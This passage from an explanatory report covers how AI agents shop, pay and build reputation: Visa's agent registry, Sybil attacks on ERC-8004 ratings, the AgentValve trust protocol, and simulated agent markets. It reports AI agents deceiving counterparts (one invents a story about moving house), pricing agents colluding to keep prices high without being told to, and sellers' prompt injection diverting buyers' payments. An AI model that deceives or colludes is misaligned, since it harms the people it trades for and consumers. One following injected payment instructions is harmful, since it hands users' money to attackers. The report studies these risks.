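If shops admit only agents on Visa's registry, Visa decides which agents can shop there. Like other hubs, it could shut out a small developer, even one whose agent had never caused a disputed payment. Cloudflare could strengthen Visa's power, because it can check agents on behalf of many sites and turn them away before they reach the shops.

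The card networks have used their existing power against organisations they didn't want to serve. In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, although no prosecutor had charged it with a crime. Their size also worries competition authorities. The US Justice Department sued Visa in 2024, alleging that it had illegally monopolised debit card payments. Visa denies the allegation.

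A registry needs some power to keep out dishonest agents. Card networks already run the dispute process and see payment fraud across millions of shops, so they have better information than most bodies that could run a registry. They also lose business if agents make people afraid to use their cards.

Open standards somewhat limit the networks' control. Visa's protocol builds on a general way to sign web requests, so a shop could use the same software to accept agents from another registry. The FIDO Alliance could stop one company from controlling AP2, although Google, Visa and Mastercard are all members. But a shop that takes Visa's cards has a clear reason to start with Visa's list, and a new agent has little reason to join a registry that few shops use.

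Competition authorities could require networks to publish their admission rules, give reasons when they remove an agent, and allow an appeal to someone outside the network. They could also forbid networks from favouring their own agents or those of their partners. Agents can also pay through x402, but it is a poor substitute for these networks for purchases of shoes and other goods as long as buyers have to give up chargebacks to use it.

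## Reputation on a public ledger: ERC-8004

An agent that pays a stranger through x402 can't reverse the payment, so it has to judge the seller beforehand. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for publishing information about agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on compatible networks. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) present it in *ERC-8004* as an addition to A2A that lets agents choose one another without an existing relationship. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

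Anyone with a blockchain address can register an agent, rate someone else's agent or certify its work. According to CryptoSlate, Ethereum's official account promised that AI services could "interoperate without gatekeepers". An address works like an account number, but people can create as many as they like, each from a key pair. Writing to the blockchain costs a fee, known as gas.

### Three registries and one rating

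ERC-8004 has three registries. Each is a smart contract, a program that is stored on the blockchain and runs the same way for everyone.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists its services. The number is a token that the owner can transfer, according to Ethereum's *ERC 8004*. Ratings are attached to the number, so whoever buys an agent also gets its reputation. The operator can also replace the agent's model without changing the number. In the proposal's public discussion, *ERC-8004*, an AI developer called this a big gap.

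The reputation registry stores ratings, and the validation registry is meant to store the results of independent checks. Suppose the steel laboratory's agent has the number 4127, and the manufacturer wants to give it 80 out of 100 after a test:

1. The manufacturer's agent sends the reputation registry the number 4127, the value 80 and up to two tags, such as "quality". It can add a link to a file with details, for instance a proof of payment.
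2. The registry checks that the sender isn't the owner or an authorised operator of agent 4127. It doesn't check whether the manufacturer ever bought anything.
3. The registry stores the value and tags. The manufacturer can revoke the rating later, but the revoked rating stays visible.
4. Another customer asks the registry for a summary and lists the reviewers whose ratings should count. The registry returns the mean of those ratings.

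The blockchain therefore holds no official score. A website that counts every review shows one score for the laboratory, and a customer that counts only reviews from its business partners may get a different one or none at all.

### Three blockchains up to May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. It found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

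| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
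| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never had a link to a registration file, and 446 transactions created almost half of all agents in batches. About 49,000 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, share one description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". But some bulk registration is legitimate. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents and transferred almost all of them to separate addresses.

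Xiong and colleagues counted the services that the files declare, though their abstract calls these services "live". The share that would answer a request could be lower still. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents registered there. Of these, 2,144 had a link to a file, and only 72 of those files could be retrieved and read. A single address had written 645 of the 980 ratings that the 10,000 agents had received.

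The ratings are also hard to compare because the registry lets reviewers use any scale. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100, so averaging a perfect 5 with a good 80 gives 42.5. On Base, 730 entries above 100 are revenue figures, not ratings.

Hardly any ratings come with evidence of a deal, and the registry doesn't check the evidence that reviewers do supply. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for payments themselves. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses. The others may still have dealt with the agents they rated, by paying another way or using a free service, but a customer can't tell from the ratings.

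### How the study identified Sybils

Someone has to send a new address some of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's address back to whoever first funded it, and flagged reviewers who shared a first funder. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also linked groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one blockchain.

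This method can flag honest reviewers. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may have the same first funder. The study excludes smart contracts as funders but doesn't mention excluding exchanges' ordinary wallets. A company that gives each customer's agent a little money for fees would also make those customers look like Sybils.

The main rule can also miss Sybils, for instance if an attacker funds each address from a different source. It excludes smart contracts as funders, so it doesn't link wallets funded by the same contract. Xiong and colleagues found 80 such wallets on Base by other means. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

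Some flagged groups behave in ways that are unlikely to be a coincidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings there. Exactly 70 was the score in 73% of their ratings.

A seller trying to look good would be unlikely to choose a score of 70, however. Xiong and colleagues took agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings and recalculated their mean scores without the flagged ones. On Ethereum, flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points, but they had lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base. Some groups may therefore be automated rating services that use many addresses with no intent to deceive, though their ratings only appear to be independent opinions.

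The flagged ratings on Ethereum look more like deliberate promotion. Among rated agents there with a valid file and a listed service, the ones a customer is most likely to consider, 81% had flagged ratings, compared with 26% of all rated agents.

### The price of a better score

Suppose the laboratory has nine ratings of 80, and many customers' agents buy only from sellers with a mean of at least 90. If the highest possible rating is 100, the laboratory needs k false ratings of 100, where

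(9 × 80 + 100k)/(9 + k) = 90.

This gives 720 + 100k = 810 + 90k, so k is 9.

The median cost of one rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base, so nine ratings would cost about 50 cents, 4 cents and 2 cents. These figures cover only the fee for writing the ratings, not the cost of funding new wallets or buying anything from the laboratory. But the attacker doesn't have to buy anything, and needs only one new wallet because the registry accepts repeated ratings from the same address. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

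One false rating would be enough, because the registry allows values far above 100. A single rating of 180 brings the mean to 90, since (720 + 180)/10 = 90. A competitor could lower the mean to zero with a single rating of −720. More honest ratings don't help much, because the attacker can choose a larger number for the same fee.

The sums at stake have also been small. On Base, agents with identifiable payments had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. Xiong and colleagues counted only payments that clearly belonged to one agent, so the true amounts may be higher. Still, the median is 259 times the cost of a rating.

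### The designers' reply

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the proposal and revised the paper after the team commented. According to the paper, the designers meant the registry only to make ratings public, with scoring done off the blockchain. According to the specification, averaging the ratings of all reviewers invites Sybil attacks, so customers have to specify whose ratings to count. Specialised services are expected to assess the reviewers.

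This is a fair reply to the attack on the mean, because the nine false ratings don't affect a customer that counts only reviewers it knows. But rated agents average only 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain, so a customer that ignores strangers' ratings will often have none left.

Scoring services can do some of this work, and one called Helixa already calculates its own score for agents on Base. But these services start from the same ratings and can't recover evidence of unrecorded deals. Customers also have to decide which service to trust. That brings back a kind of gatekeeper, though a less powerful one, because any rival can read the same ratings and publish different scores.

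### Six proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes to the standard but didn't build or test them. The laboratory's nine ratings of 80 still show roughly what each change could do.

| Change | What it would stop | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| A standard test of whether an agent is live | Placeholders in search results | A dishonest agent with a valid file |
| A fixed unit and range for each tag | The rating of 180, and mixed scales | Nine ratings of 100 |
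| A median or trimmed mean, with a limit per reviewer | One extreme rating, or nine from one wallet | Many ratings from many wallets |
| Ratings tied to a payment or task that others can verify | Ratings from people who never dealt with the agent | A seller that buys from itself |
| A cost that rises with a rating's influence | Changing a valuable score for a few cents | An attack that earns more than it costs |
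| A limit on the influence of wallets with the same funder | Many wallets funded from one source | Wallets funded from separate sources |

A median protects an agent only while honest ratings outnumber false ones. If an agent has nine honest ratings of 80, nine false ratings of 100 raise both the median and the mean to 90. A tenth false rating raises the median to 100 but the mean only to about 90.5.

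Tying ratings to payments protects better against false ratings from rivals than from the seller. A rival that wants to damage the laboratory's score would have to buy from it first. The laboratory can pay itself from another wallet and get the money back, so it loses only the fees. Payments can also be hard to match with agents. On Base, 669 ratings came with a reference to an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went into one shared escrow contract, which holds the money until the job is done. The payment into escrow doesn't show which agent will receive the money.

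The limit per funder would make a Sybil attack harder, but it would also repeat the detection method's errors. Honest customers of the same exchange might have to share a single reviewer's influence.

### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) proposes a protocol that limits what honest parties can lose instead of trying to produce a reliable score. Each party extends trust, measured in money, to parties it has dealt with. An agent can pay a stranger only as much as the chains of trust between them can support. Tran and colleagues' voting system limits false votes in a similar way.

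Suppose the laboratory is dishonest and has created 10,000 false identities:

| Who extends trust | To whom | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Acme | $50 |
| Manufacturer | Carrier | $50 |
| Acme | Laboratory | $10 |
| Carrier | Laboratory | $10 |
| Laboratory | Each of its false identities | $1,000 |

The manufacturer has never dealt with the laboratory, but it can pay the laboratory up to $20 because Acme and the carrier each trust the laboratory with $10. The money goes directly to the laboratory, and the chains only determine how much the protocol allows. The $20 limit covers the laboratory and all its false identities together, despite the $1,000 links behind the laboratory, because every chain that reaches them uses one of the two $10 links.

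If the manufacturer pays $15, the protocol reserves $15 of the $20, and only $5 is available for other payments to the group. What happens next depends on the manufacturer's feedback:

- Good feedback frees the $15 and creates a new link of $15 from the manufacturer to the laboratory.
- Neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, frees the $15 without creating a link.
- Bad feedback permanently removes the $15 of trust, which leaves the group with $5.

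In every case the laboratory keeps the payment, so the protocol limits the loss but doesn't refund it.

The limit also caps losses at any one moment but not over time. After good feedback, the laboratory's group could receive up to $35 at once, so an attacker can do honest work first and cheat later. And if the manufacturer discovers a false test result only after the deadline, the protocol has already freed the trust for the laboratory to use again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest different deadlines for different services, but a longer deadline ties up trust for longer.

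Dishonest buyers can cause damage too, because their bad feedback destroys trust between honest parties. They generally have to pay honest sellers first, and the protocol limits the length of each chain. If a chain can have at most six links, buyers can destroy at most $5 of that trust for each dollar they pay to honest sellers. A buyer can also block trust without giving bad feedback, by reserving it until the deadline and then reserving it again. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

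### Tests with real and artificial networks

Zhang and colleagues tested the protocol on a local copy of Ethereum's software. They built a trust network from payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents from January to August 2026, treating each past payment as if it had ended in good feedback. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links.

With up to 10,000 Sybils, the possible loss stayed at the limit set by honest parties' links. Under two simpler rules, one that counted good ratings and one that added up their reported value, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of Sybils. This follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the prototype works as intended.

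To test how many honest payments get through, Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments between owners connected by at least one chain. No payment was larger than the median link of about $12. With the strictest limits on the number and length of chains, 13% went through, and with the loosest, 50% did. Another 44% couldn't have gone through under any limits because there wasn't enough trust along the chains.

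Those figures also leave out most pairs of owners, because only 1.8% of ordered pairs had any chain between them. A payment between two owners picked at random would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. In an artificial network of 8,192 members with six links each, every payment went through under the loosest limits, so AgentValve might work much better in a busy market than in a new one.

The real network also depended heavily on a few links. Removing the most central one cut off 12% of the connected pairs.

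A payment to a seller that the buyer already trusts directly would cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees. That fee is acceptable for a $15 job but not for a one-cent web page. A payment over several chains costs more.

### What newcomers pay

A new seller has no links, so nobody can pay it through the network. AgentValve lets the seller buy its first link from a "TrustRoot", one of a few parties that the protocol assumes to be honest. The fee is nonrefundable and equals the amount of trust, so a laboratory that wants to accept jobs of up to $20 pays $20.

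This makes Sybils unprofitable at the start, since an attacker pays as much for a link as it can steal through it at once. An honest laboratory can reuse the link after each satisfied customer, and good feedback from these customers creates new links. At a 20% profit per job, it earns back the $20 fee after five $20 jobs. But a laboratory whose typical job costs $2,000 would have to pay $2,000 to offer one to its first customer, or start with much smaller jobs. Like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, this favours newcomers with money.

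New buyers have an easier start because they can make a first payment without a fee if a TrustRoot trusts the seller enough. Somebody has to choose the TrustRoots, which are trust anchors like EigenTrust's pre-trusted parties. The limit on losses may not hold if a TrustRoot is dishonest.

### Stakes and independent validation

ERC-8004's designers expected ratings to be enough for small jobs, and included a validation registry for stronger checks when more money is at risk. Polygon's developer documentation describes the registry as a log of requests and responses. An agent asks a validator to check a piece of work, and the validator publishes its result.

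A validator can check an agent's work by repeating it. The validator also deposits a stake, and loses some or all of it, a penalty known as slashing, if it certifies a false result. Suppose an agent offers a validator $50 for a false certificate, and one false certificate in ten is discovered. Taking the bribe loses the validator money on average only if the penalty exceeds $500. The stake has to be larger still if the validator can issue several false certificates before anyone catches it.

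Slashing also requires a way to show that the certificate was false. This is easy for a calculation with one correct answer. But a language model may give two different, equally good answers to the same question, so a difference between them is weak evidence that the certificate was false.

Other validators could rely on cryptographic proofs or processors' attestations, but these can take a lot of computation to check on a blockchain. In the *ERC-8004* discussion, a developer from the company Sparsity warned that checking a processor's attestation can easily exceed the blockchain's computation limit. The developer recommended checking attestations in batches off the blockchain and offered Sparsity's own design.

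Open access causes the same problem for validation as for ratings. If anyone can act as a validator, the laboratory can set one up to certify its own work. A customer therefore has to know which validators to accept, and check that each has staked enough for the job.

There was little sign in 2026 that agents used the validation registry. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on the main networks of the three blockchains by 13 May, although the other two registries had been running there for more than three months. Quicknode (2026), which provides access to blockchains, also listed the validation registry as pending on main networks and available only on test networks, on a page last updated on 26 April. The registry may have launched on main networks since. Agents have continued to register, and Zhang and colleagues cite a count of more than 550,000 by October.

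## Experiments with markets and shared resources run by AI agents

In a simulated market, researchers can run the same agents twice and change only one rule or number. They can't do this with real trade, such as by rerunning a month on Ethereum without ratings to see whether the agents behave worse. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which sellers can advertise bad goods as good ones. Buyers can see sellers' ratings in every version, but only one version has warranties. If the models, prices and other instructions stay the same and there is less deception in the version with warranties, the warranties are the likely cause. Each version needs several runs because language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

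Simulations also let researchers test attacks that no real marketplace would try on its customers. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which one dishonest seller mounts a Sybil attack, using multiple identities that each have their own rating.

### A hundred buyers and 300 businesses

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors for simulated customers, while other agents represented the businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a list, asked businesses about prices and amenities, received offers and paid for one. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The team ran each experiment five times.

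The models tested in *Magentic Marketplace* included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models. In a talk on the paper, Bansal calls the results early findings.

An order counted as a success only if it met all of the customer's requirements. The customer then gained twice the usual price of the items, minus the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $10 for flautas that usually cost $11 gained $12, which is $22 minus $10. If the customer also required live music and the restaurant had none, the customer lost the $10.

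When the software gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, the top models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the highest possible total gain. The commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying the cheapest matching items without checking amenities when agents had to search for themselves.

When the team lengthened the list of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. The text of Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary for general readers, gives GPT-5's fall as 30%, from 2,000 to 1,400, but its chart shows a fall to about 1,100, which matches the paper.

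Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its customers' gain still fell by about a fifth. Bansal and colleagues suspect that talking to unsuitable businesses gave the agents more text to keep track of and brought in poor offers early.

Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third, so a business would gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price. The reported percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per test, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. If the offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. A marketplace might remove the advantage of answering first by holding all offers until a deadline and releasing them together.

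Some businesses lied in their descriptions. They claimed a Michelin listing, invented 50,000 satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the attacker. The two small models also fell for invented awards and reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attacks but sometimes fell for a fake emergency warning that the rivals were under investigation. The market had no ratings or refunds, so sellers faced no later consequences for lying.

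### Bargaining for real people

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let agents trade personal belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. Its model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell (*Project Deal*, 2026). With $100 to spend, each person's agent then bargained without further human input.

Four copies of the market ran at once, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The participants actually exchanged the goods from one of the Opus-only markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Across all four markets, agents made 782 deals.

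| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. The median item sold for $12, so the better model was worth about a fifth of that price to buyers and sellers alike. Anthropic notes that the price estimates come only from completed deals and may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

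People with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed the difference. On a fairness scale where 4 is even, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Customer ratings are therefore unlikely to reveal that an agent bargains badly, because customers don't see the price a better agent would have got.

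The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and the company had designed the market to be friendly. Even so, one agent made up a story about moving house, and another bought its owner a snowboard he already had.

### Sharing a fishery

Agents that share a resource can harm one another without making any deal. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a test of this. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the agents start with a shared pool of 100 units of fish, and in each of 12 rounds every agent privately decides how much to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 100, but the pool collapses if it falls below 5.

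If five agents each take 10, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they each take 15, only 25 remain and grow to 50, which is too few for each agent to take 15 again. Other versions apply the same rules to a shared pasture or a polluted river instead of fish.

According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models originally tested sustained the shared resource. Most of the others failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of what they took. Piatti and colleagues found that agents overfished more when they couldn't talk between rounds. It also helped to remind each agent what would happen if everyone took as much as it planned to.

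*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews later experiments and finds that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation, and that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by doing so.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and can make their own laws. They discuss a rule, write it as a short computer program and vote on it. A law can fine an agent for taking too much, move fish between agents or expel a member. In the hardest version, where fishing alone can't support all five, the agents readily drafted laws to expel a member but almost never passed them.

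The experiment shows that a penalty can exist in the rules and still have little effect if the members have to vote for it. It doesn't show that agents would refuse to punish a cheat, because the expelled agent need not have done anything wrong. The experimenters could make the agents more or less willing to sacrifice members, so another prompt might have given a different result.

### Records, contracts and gossip

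Two studies from 2026 tested whether keeping a record of agents' conduct makes them cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such records with other ways of encouraging cooperation in four games. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets 0. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The team told each agent to maximise its own points, tried every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

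In the table, 0% means agents earned no more than if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. For the last column, the team simulated users switching to whichever models earned more.

| Rule | Average result | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no further rule | 7% | 2% |
| Same partners, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
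| New partners, each with a record of its recent rounds | 32% | Not calculated |
| The same, plus the records of its earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| A mediator that agents can let decide for them | 70% | 100% |
| Binding payments that depend on what each agent does | 80% | 100% |

A record helped much less than it should have. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma again needs only a 50% chance of another round for cooperation to be worthwhile. The average was lower with earlier partners' records added, although the margins of error overlap. Those records should help agents tell cheating from punishment, but Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

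The agents also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. In further tests of the prisoner's dilemma, records worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The models may therefore have been reacting to the text of the record without working out how it would affect their future.

Contracts, which the agents proposed and voted on, worked best on average, but they need someone to enforce the payments. They also affected who got the gains. Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the fully cooperative payoff, while Claude, which was sometimes too generous to agents that defected, earned about 56%.

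Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, replaced the formal record with gossip and tested eight models. In their main game, one agent can give up points so that another gains more, and no pair meets twice. The potential recipient then tells everyone how the other agent behaved, in one of five tones. If helping takes 1 point from the giver and gives the recipient 5, cooperation can be worthwhile once a point in the next round is worth at least 0.2 points today.

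Without gossip, GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped. Gossip consistently increased cooperation, and the agents gradually stopped helping those that kept refusing to help others. They could filter out some false gossip by comparing it with their own experience. Simple labels of good or bad couldn't fully replace the gossip messages.

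These results may not conflict with the weak effect of records in CoopEval. A message such as "she let me down after I had helped others" already contains a judgement that the reader would have to work out from a list of past moves. But the two teams used different games and mostly different models, so this explanation is only a guess.

In both studies' reputation games, the software paired the agents at random. An agent with a bad record could lose its partner's cooperation, but a customer couldn't switch to a better supplier. Agents in a real market can usually choose their partners, which might make reputation more effective. It could also make records more harmful if all agents avoid newcomers.

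### From four agents to 256

These experiments put only a few agents in each game because every decision requires a call to a language model. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies as code instead of calling a model for each decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three games, half with instructions to be selfish and half with instructions to help the group. The team could then run groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents.

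In one game, each agent chooses between a small harvest and one twice as large. If every agent takes the small harvest, half the stock remains and grows back completely. In larger groups, a greedy agent bears less of the damage it causes. One greedy agent in a group of four reduces the next round's stock by about 16%, while one in a group of 64 reduces it by only 0.8%, although it still takes twice as much as the others.

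Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of others who earned more. Larger groups ended up with mostly selfish strategies and low total earnings.

In CoopEval, by contrast, cooperation increased when users switched to models that earned more. Its agents played in groups of two or three, under rules that let them reward or punish particular partners or make binding agreements. In the experiment with larger groups, agents were anonymous, couldn't talk and knew only how many had cooperated in the last round, so they couldn't single out a selfish agent that kept earning more than its neighbours. That experiment shows what happens in large groups without records of who cooperated or rules like CoopEval's, but not whether such records would work for 256 agents.

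### Copies of the same model

Many experiments give every agent the same model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does this in groups of three and five so that no agent becomes a leader just because its model is more capable. But the results may then depend heavily on the model chosen.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) reports average payoffs for groups made up entirely of one model:

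| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.62 | 5.00 | 2.44 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | −0.73 | −1.39 | −0.38 |

In a weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the member that contributes least. Copies of one model do well if they all make the same high contribution, and the Opus groups got exactly 5 points every time. In a volunteer's dilemma, one member has to make a sacrifice for the others, and the group wastes effort if several do. The same Opus model had the lowest average in this game. Because choosing alike can help in one game and hurt in another, a test on a single game is weak evidence of how copies of a model will behave in a market.

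### Sellers that keep prices high

Sellers can also cooperate too much. Fish and colleagues let language models set prices for competing firms. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they wanted to know whether the agents would set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents did, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

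Calvano and colleagues (2020) had found that simpler programs, which learned by trial and error and never communicated, also kept prices high. When one program cut its price, the other lowered its own for a few rounds, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Language models can also divide a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms specialised in different products without exchanging messages.

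Suppose two suppliers together sell 100 boxes of bearings each round, and each box costs $10 to make. If both charge $14, each sells 50 boxes and makes $200. A supplier that cuts its price to $13 sells all 100 and makes $300. But if both charge $11 from the next round on, each makes only $50 a round. Undercutting therefore gains a supplier $100 now and loses it $150 in every later round. By the same calculation as for honest dealing, high prices last if d is at least 0.4. Customers then pay $1,400 a round instead of the $1,100 they would pay at the lower price.

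A shared record of late deliveries can help buyers by giving suppliers a reason to keep their promises. But if the record also shows every price cut immediately, it can keep prices high, because competitors can respond to a discount before the supplier offering it gains much. A marketplace could publish delivery records and keep negotiated prices private, although customers would then find it harder to compare prices.

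High prices are harder to maintain with more sellers. If ten suppliers share the same 100 boxes, each makes only $40 at the high price but can still make $300 by undercutting, so the d needed to sustain the high price rises to about 0.9. Adding participants can therefore protect buyers in a market, even though it endangers a shared fishery. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments with people support this, but that most studies of pricing algorithms have only two sellers.

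Differences between sellers can help buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models two selling agents and finds that the less patient one has more reason to undercut the other, which makes high prices harder to sustain. Sellers that all use the same AI model may lack such differences.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that in local markets with two competing firms, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The study concerned ordinary pricing software, so it doesn't show how language models would behave, but it suggests that the effect also occurs in real markets, not only in simulations.

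### How far the results apply

Most of these markets are much smaller and simpler than real ones. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) set out its predictions and planned analysis before its main runs, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. But every agent in those runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and the groups had only 12 to 20 members. The paper also states that its simulations are neither real markets nor deployments.

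The agents also usually play for points. Their operators don't lose money, rewrite the agents' instructions after poor results, or sue suppliers. The Anthropic experiment had real owners and goods, but the participants started with $100 from their employer and traded with coworkers they would see again.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) had agents play a network game designed for people. The groups cooperated much as human groups do, but the individual agents did not behave like individual people. An experiment with agents that matches the human average may therefore still be wrong about what people would do under different rules.

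Prompt wording is another source of uncertainty. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in a prompt among the known weaknesses of language models. Wording affected the price-setting agents, but telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in Project Deal. Anthropic notes that this result is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study in which prompting strategies affected how well agents did.

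Several teams have found high prices with different learning programs, including when sellers take turns setting prices and when they observe one another imperfectly. Another group has repeated and extended GovSim in other languages. Anthropic cites an earlier study that also found larger models to be better negotiators. The preference for early offers appeared in several models and in both kinds of business, but only in one team's simulated market. The evidence that cooperation declines in larger groups of language-model agents also comes from a single study, by its own account the first to test hundreds of them in such games.

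## Moltbook, a social network for agents

The largest of those experiments ran 256 agents at a time, and one team controlled them all. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened on 28 January 2026, soon had more than 100,000 active agents with thousands of different owners. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, meant only agents to take part and invited humans to watch. As on Reddit, agents post in topic groups, comment, and vote posts up or down, and upvotes earn the author points called karma.

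Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. To enroll an agent, its owner sends it a sign-up link. The agent registers itself and receives an API key, a secret code that it attaches to every later request. Linking the account to a human owner is optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). After registering, the agent periodically reads new posts and decides whether to write something.

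At first, the site had no way to check whether an agent had written a post. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company posed as a bot to join and found mostly spam and scams. In February, Moltbook added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people. But a person can give the puzzle to a model, so a correct answer doesn't show who decided what to post.

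Meta bought Moltbook in March, and Schlicht and his co-founder joined Meta's AI lab, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The site was still running in October, with about 10,000 new posts a day but far fewer active agents than at launch.

### Accounts, active agents and owners

Moltbook's own figures are for registrations, which are free. Wiz, a security company that got into the site's database, counted the owners behind the registered accounts in *Hacking Moltbook*. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted the accounts that had posted or commented.

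| What is counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts, end of January | 1.5 million | Moltbook |
| Registered accounts, March | About 2.8 million | Moltbook, via TechRadar |
| Human owners, end of January | About 17,000 | Wiz |
| Accounts active in the busiest week | About 124,000 | De Marzo and colleagues |
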